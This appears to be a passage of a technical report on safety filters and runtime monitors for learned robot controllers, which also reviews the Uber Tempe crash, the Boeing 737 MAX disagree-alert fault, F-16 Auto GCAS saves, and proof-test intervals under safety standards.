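They found a similar problem with a pole balanced on a moving cart. The filter kept the pole within 60 degrees of upright, but the cart kept drifting away. A redesigned controller, which stabilised the cart within the filter's limits, stopped the drift when the barrier gain was 10 but not when it was 2. In a second version, the cart had an additional motor that could turn the pole directly. A filter with an extra condition on the cart's motion then kept both the pole and the cart under control.

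### Interventions that lead to unfamiliar states

Imitation-learning policies also have difficulty after an intervention, because they have learned only from the situations in their demonstrations. In the sponge experiment of Huang and colleagues, for example, a filter prevented every collision but the arm rarely finished its task. The invariance proof still holds in such cases because it covers any action the policy outputs, but it does not guarantee that the robot will complete the task.

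Römer and colleagues compared two ways of intervening. A real robot arm had to put red blocks into a box while a person removed green ones from the same table. The arm had to be at a complete stop whenever contact was possible. Without a filter, the policy finished the task in 77% of runs, but every run contained a safety violation.

A barrier filter steered the arm away from the person's hand. This often moved the arm to positions that were not in the 50 demonstrations, and the policy recovered poorly from them. The policy finished the task in 43% of runs. A second filter, *path-consistent safety filtering*, slows or stops the arm without moving it off its intended path. The policy finished in 80% of runs with this filter, with no violations. With 30 runs per condition, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

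The path-consistent filter works as follows:

1. The policy proposes a batch of future movements.
2. A planner turns them into one smooth path that the arm can follow.
3. Up to 1,000 times per second, the filter checks a short further movement along this path, followed by a stop on the same path. It compares the space that the arm could occupy with everywhere the person could reach in that time.
4. If the check passes, the arm continues. If not, it carries out the last stop that passed.

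For this to work, the policy's inputs from a slowed arm must also resemble those it was trained on. Römer and colleagues therefore gave the policy only camera images and joint angles, not speeds. An arm paused halfway along its path then provides much the same input as one moving through the same point.

In simulation, the path-consistent filter averaged a 69% success rate over three tasks, against 70% for the same planner without the filter. The barrier filter averaged only 4%. The obstacles in these tests were moving and eventually got out of the way. If an obstacle stays on the path, braking along that path leaves the arm stopped. Römer and colleagues leave replanning around such obstacles to future work.

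### Learned barriers

All these proofs require a model of how the robot moves. Engineers often have no such model for a policy that acts on camera images, so they train a network to estimate which states are safe and rely on evidence from data instead of a proof.

Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, built a safety filter for a robot arm that picks up objects. They made a simulator from photographs of the workspace and ran the policy about 500 times per task, with objects moved or commands disturbed. About 40% of the attempts failed. They then trained a network on these attempts to output a score that estimates how close the rest of an attempt will come to failure. While the score is positive, the filter passes the policy's action unchanged. When it is negative, the filter adjusts the action to raise the score.

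With the filter, the real arm succeeded in all 50 attempts at each of the two tasks, up from a success rate of 20–25%. This is good evidence that the corrections work under the tested conditions, but the trials measured task success, not harm. Ahmed and Begum call their safe set "empirical" because they cannot prove that the robot will stay inside it. On held-out data, the network classified 0.84% of unsafe cases as safe. The simulator had also predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality, so the learned boundary may be too permissive where the gripper touches an object. The assurance applies only if objects lie within 5 cm and 30 degrees of their positions in the demonstrations.

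A learned barrier can also detect unsafe actions without showing how to correct them. Ahmed and Begum trained a second network only to separate safe cases from unsafe ones. It gave the unsafe case the worse score in 98.7% of comparisons. But its score was almost flat in the unsafe region, so the filter could not use it to determine which change would improve the action. Corrections based on this network led back to a safe action only 6.9% of the time, compared with 100% for the main network. Ahmed and Begum judged these corrections by their own kind of safety score, which probably favours their method, but a flat score would be a problem however the corrections were judged.

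### Testing a learned barrier at every step

Ordinary operation can reveal that a learned barrier is wrong, even if the monitor never intervenes. Cao, Wu and colleagues, whose robot-arm monitor appeared in the fault-injection tests, base their method on a learned barrier *B* that measures danger. *B* is never negative, and it is at least 1 wherever the robot has left the safe set. From any safe state, its average value at the next step should be no higher than its current value.

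If this *barrier condition* holds everywhere in the safe set, the chance that the robot ever leaves the set is at most the starting value of *B*. For example, suppose *B* starts at 0.05. *B* is at least 1 when a run leaves the set, so if more than 5% of runs left, the average of *B* across all runs would rise above 0.05, which the condition rules out.

Since *B* is learned, the condition may be false. The monitor tests it by placing an imaginary bet against it at every step:

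1. The monitor starts each episode with a score of 1.
2. Before each step, it chooses a stake λ, using only what it has seen so far.
3. After the step, it multiplies the score by 1 + λ × (change in *B*).
4. It raises an alarm if the score reaches 1/*p*, where *p* is the accepted chance of a false alarm per episode.

If the barrier condition holds, no choice of stakes can make the score grow on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the score ever reaching 1/*p* is at most *p*. With *p* = 5%, the alarm threshold is 20. The test is *anytime-valid*, meaning this bound holds even though the monitor checks the score at every step and can stop at any time. An ordinary statistical test repeated at every step would raise false alarms far more often than its stated rate.

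The choice of stakes affects how quickly the monitor finds a bad barrier. With a stake of 1/*B*, the score is the current value of *B* divided by its starting value. If *B* repeatedly doubles and falls back, this score never exceeds 2. Cao, Wu and colleagues instead raise the stake after recent increases and bet nothing after recent decreases. In the ideal case, the monitor would bet fully on each doubling and nothing on each fall, and five doublings would bring the score to 32.

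A monitor can detect that a barrier condition has failed even in a run that stays safe. In one simulation, Cao, Wu and colleagues took a system with a valid barrier and added a disturbance from step 100 onwards, which made the barrier condition false. None of a million runs left the safe set, but the monitor raised an alarm in 47% of them. After they retrained the barrier for the new conditions, the alarms disappeared. With two valid barriers and a constant threshold, the alarm rate was at most 0.9% from any tested starting state, below the permitted 5%.

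The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence. The test can check the barrier condition only in states the robot visits. A robot that always turns back at 0.8 m from a wall provides no data about the barrier at 0.3 m, where the monitor would have to act. Even in states the robot does visit, the condition may fail too slightly or too briefly for the score to reach the threshold.

The test also applies only to one particular controller. The average change in *B* depends on what the controller does, so retraining it can make a valid barrier invalid. A proof that holds for any controller remains valid after retraining.

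An alarm is evidence that the barrier is wrong, but it doesn't predict harm. Cao, Wu and colleagues point out that a robot can move towards danger without an alarm as long as *B* meets the condition. In another simulation, where the barrier had been wrong from the start, 42.9% of runs left the safe set. Stopping at the alarm reduced this to 22.7%, so about half of the exits still happened.

The limit on false alarms applies to each episode, so with *p* = 5%, a valid barrier could cause up to five false alarms per 100 episodes on average. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 100 episodes below 5%, engineers could set *p* to 0.05%. That would raise the threshold from 20 to 2,000, so the monitor would take longer to detect a bad barrier.

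Finally, the score contains no information about the emergency stop. The monitor calculates the score from the robot's observed states, which the stop does not affect until an alarm triggers it. If the stop command were disconnected from the brakes, every score up to the first alarm would be the same.

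## Safety functions found not to work when they were needed

Accident investigators sometimes find that a vehicle had been operating for months without a working safety function. In one case from 2018, engineers had switched the function off on purpose. In another case from that year, a software change had disabled it, and the manufacturer did not notice for two years.

### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe

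On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo XC90 killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was still developing the automated driving system it had installed in the car. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), this braking was active when a person drove the car and switched off automatically whenever Uber's system took over. Volvo and Uber gave two reasons for switching it off. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each system might misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to assign priority if both systems sent braking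 commands.

Uber's system could also brake in an emergency, but Uber had restricted this to avoid needless hard stops. If preventing a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a very abrupt increase in braking, the system did not brake for one second. This gave it time to check the hazard and the operator time to act. It then braked hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

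The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The system classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it stopped using her earlier movements. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed its response for one second, as designed. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television show, had looked up about a second before impact.

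The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, with Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It also concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection by switching off Volvo's braking without fully replacing it.

Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and all 20 runs were variations of one situation, so the results do not show how well the system works in general. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, provided some independent support when it drove the same model at the same speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

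Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash. Because the operators could step in, those trips were weak evidence that the cars didn't need Volvo's braking. Several operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks.

The operator was therefore also a safety monitor, and her inattention had also gone unnoticed. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had no reprimands and had received an award for her performance. A camera in the car pointed at her, but Uber rarely reviewed such footage. On the night of the crash, she was looking down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB cites research showing that people become worse at detecting failures when an automated system rarely fails, so a long uneventful record can make a human monitor less effective, while a braking program is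 not affected in this way.

Uber later solved both technical problems that had led it to switch off Volvo's braking. It moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command should take priority. When tests on public roads resumed in December 2018, Volvo's braking stayed on during automated driving. Uber also dropped the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms, although its cars were by then limited to 25 mph.

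### A missing alert on about 200 aircraft

The Boeing 737 MAX case shows how a latent fault can arise and persist, although it does not involve a learned controller. The function that failed was a cockpit message, which could not override anything.

The aircraft has two sensors that measure its angle of attack, the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. A message should appear if the two readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds, which suggests a sensor has failed. Boeing intended this alert to be standard on every MAX. Airlines could also buy an optional dial that displayed the angle.

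The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) traces the fault to a fix for an earlier one. In May 2015, Boeing found that the alert could appear even when one side had no valid sensor data. In July, its software supplier fixed this by making the program show the alert only if the dial was on display. As a result, the alert could never appear on an aircraft without the dial. Boeing accepted the new software after testing showed that the original problem was gone.

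The MAX entered service in May 2017, and Boeing discovered the fault in routine tests that August. Its engineers judged that the missing alert did not affect safety, and the company postponed the repair until 2020. It drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. A year after the discovery, the manual it supplied to Lion Air still described the alert as working.

By November 2018, Boeing had delivered about 250 MAX aircraft. More than 80% had no dial, so the alert did not work on about 200 of them. Their pilots could not have noticed this while both sensors agreed, because a working alert would not have lit up either.

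On 28 October 2018, mechanics installed a replacement sensor on a Lion Air MAX. Its readings were wrong by 21 degrees, which would have triggered the disagree alert if the alert had been working. On the next flight, the crew struggled with an automatic system that pushed the nose down in response to the false readings, but landed safely. The aircraft crashed the following day, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing told the US aviation regulator about the missing alert only after this crash, according to AIN's *Boeing Describes Why Max Did Not Carry Disagree Alert* (2019).

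The alert might have led mechanics to the bad sensor after the flight on 28 October, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure counts this among three missed chances to find it. But nobody can show that the alert would have saved the aircraft. Boeing and the regulator both maintain that the alert was not critical to safety, and the crew of the last flight would still have had to deal with the automatic system. The Democratic staff who wrote the committee's report judge Boeing harshly, but their history of the fault comes largely from documents that Boeing and its supplier provided.

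### The F-16's record of saves

The F-16's ground-collision system, which monitors a human pilot, has worked in documented emergencies. Hobbs and colleagues describe one from May 2016, when a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. The system rolled the aircraft level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

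The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, lists 12 saves and 13 pilots. Neither count is dated, so they may differ because one is more recent.

These saves are good evidence that the system works from sensor to control surface in real emergencies. They do not show what share of ground collisions it prevents, because that also depends on how many F-16s hit the ground while the system was running. The Air Force Research Laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such fatal crashes. A dozen saves cannot confirm that figure, since even 12 successes in a row would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 22%. But the potential benefit is large. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16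 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground.

According to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, the system "should only activate when required to prevent ground collisions", so its developers triggered it deliberately. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that one series of flight tests before the system entered service included about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours, or roughly 11 per hour. The magazine also reports that the squadron that tested the system has continued to test fixes for problems found in the field.

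### Latent faults in safety standards

Safety standards require engineers to look for hidden faults before the safety function is needed. ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, defines a latent fault as one that no safety mechanism detects and the driver does not notice within a set time. Such a fault is dangerous only in combination with another failure, as when automatic emergency braking has stopped working and the driver also fails to brake.

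The standard sets numerical targets for hardware. At the strictest safety level, latent faults should make up no more than 10% of the fault rate that remains after engineers exclude faults that are dangerous on their own. The target does not cover software mistakes like the one in Boeing's alert, which the standard addresses through rules for development and testing.

Carmakers meet such targets partly with self-tests at start-up. For example, the airbag lamp lights up briefly when a driver starts the car, to show that the lamp works, and stays on if the car detects a fault in the airbag system. A fault that this test can find should therefore stay hidden for at most one journey.

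IEC 61508, the general standard on which ISO 26262 is based, classes a safety function as *low-demand* if it is needed no more than once a year. It rates these functions by their average probability of failure on demand, the chance that the function is broken when it is needed. Operators keep this probability low by running periodic *proof tests* to find hidden faults and then repairing them. Proof tests resemble the fault-injection tests described earlier, but engineers run them on equipment in service.

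### How often to test

Suppose hidden faults arise at a constant rate λ, engineers test the function at intervals of *T*, and each test finds any fault, which they repair at once. The chance that a fault arises between two tests is about λ*T*. On average, it arises halfway through the interval and remains for the other half. The share of time during which the function is broken is therefore

average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ*T*/2.

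At one hidden fault per 100,000 hours, the formula gives:

| Test interval | Calculation | Probability of failure on demand | IEC 61508 band |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year (8,760 hours) | 0.00001 × 8,760 / 2 | 4.4% | Level 1 (1% to 10%) |
| One month (730 hours) | 0.00001 × 730 / 2 | 0.37% | Level 2 (0.1% to 1%) |
| One day (24 hours) | 0.00001 × 24 / 2 | 0.012% | Level 3 (0.01% to 0.1%) |

With one demand a year and the same hardware, the function would fail on demand about once in 23 years if tested yearly and about once in 8,300 years if tested daily. To claim one of these levels, engineers must also meet requirements for the system's design and development.

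The result depends heavily on how thorough the tests are. Suppose the daily test misses one fault in ten, and nobody finds those faults until an overhaul after ten years. The missed faults have a rate of 0.000001 per hour and a test interval of 87,600 hours, so they alone contribute 4.4%. The daily test is then hardly better than a perfect test once a year.

### Rules for industrial robots

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, states more explicitly than the previous edition which safety functions a robot needs and how reliable each must be. For many of these functions, designers use a two-channel structure called Category 3, from the machinery standard ISO 13849. An emergency stop, for instance, can have two separate circuits, either of which can stop the robot. Category 3 requires that a single fault not disable the function and that, where reasonably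 practicable, the system detect the fault at or before the next time the function is needed.

A second channel helps a great deal if the two fail independently. The chance that both are broken rises with the square of the time since the last test, and averages (λ*T*)²/3 over the interval between tests. With the fault rate above and yearly tests, the average is about 0.26% instead of 4.4%. But if both channels use the same wrong braking figure, they will both brake too late, and comparing them won't reveal the error because they will agree.

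### What a proof test can miss

The formula describes parts that work at first and break later. A wrong threshold is present from the start, and testing more often does not help if the tests cannot detect it. For example, the wall monitor with the wrong braking figure brakes only below 0.225 m instead of 0.35 m. A start-up test might feed it a simulated distance of 0.10 m and check that the brakes engage. The faulty monitor would pass every time, because 0.10 m is below both thresholds.

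A simulated distance of 0.30 m would expose the error, because the correct monitor brakes there and the faulty one does not. However, the engineer must base the test's expected result on a measurement of the robot's stopping distance. If the test program calculates that result from the same wrong braking figure, the faulty monitor will pass again. A constant simulated distance would also hide the fault in which the monitor uses the previous check's reading, since the old and new readings would be equal.

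Tests can also miss a fault that appears only in some configurations. Volvo's emergency braking was active whenever a person drove the car, so it could have passed a test in manual mode. Boeing's alert worked on aircraft with the optional dial. To find either fault, engineers would have had to test the function in the configuration where people were relying on it. On a MAX without the dial, they could have simulated a large difference between the two sensors and checked whether the message appeared. This would have revealed the fault on the first attempt, even though no part had broken.

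A proof test cannot cover a hazard that the designers never listed, because nobody has specified how the system should respond to it. Uber's driving system reported no sensor or system failures on the trip that ended in the Tempe crash. Its designers had not accounted for a pedestrian who might intend to cross the road away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its human operators to watch for this. Checking the sensors and brakes before the trip would not have revealed the omission. Uber added this case to the software after the crash.
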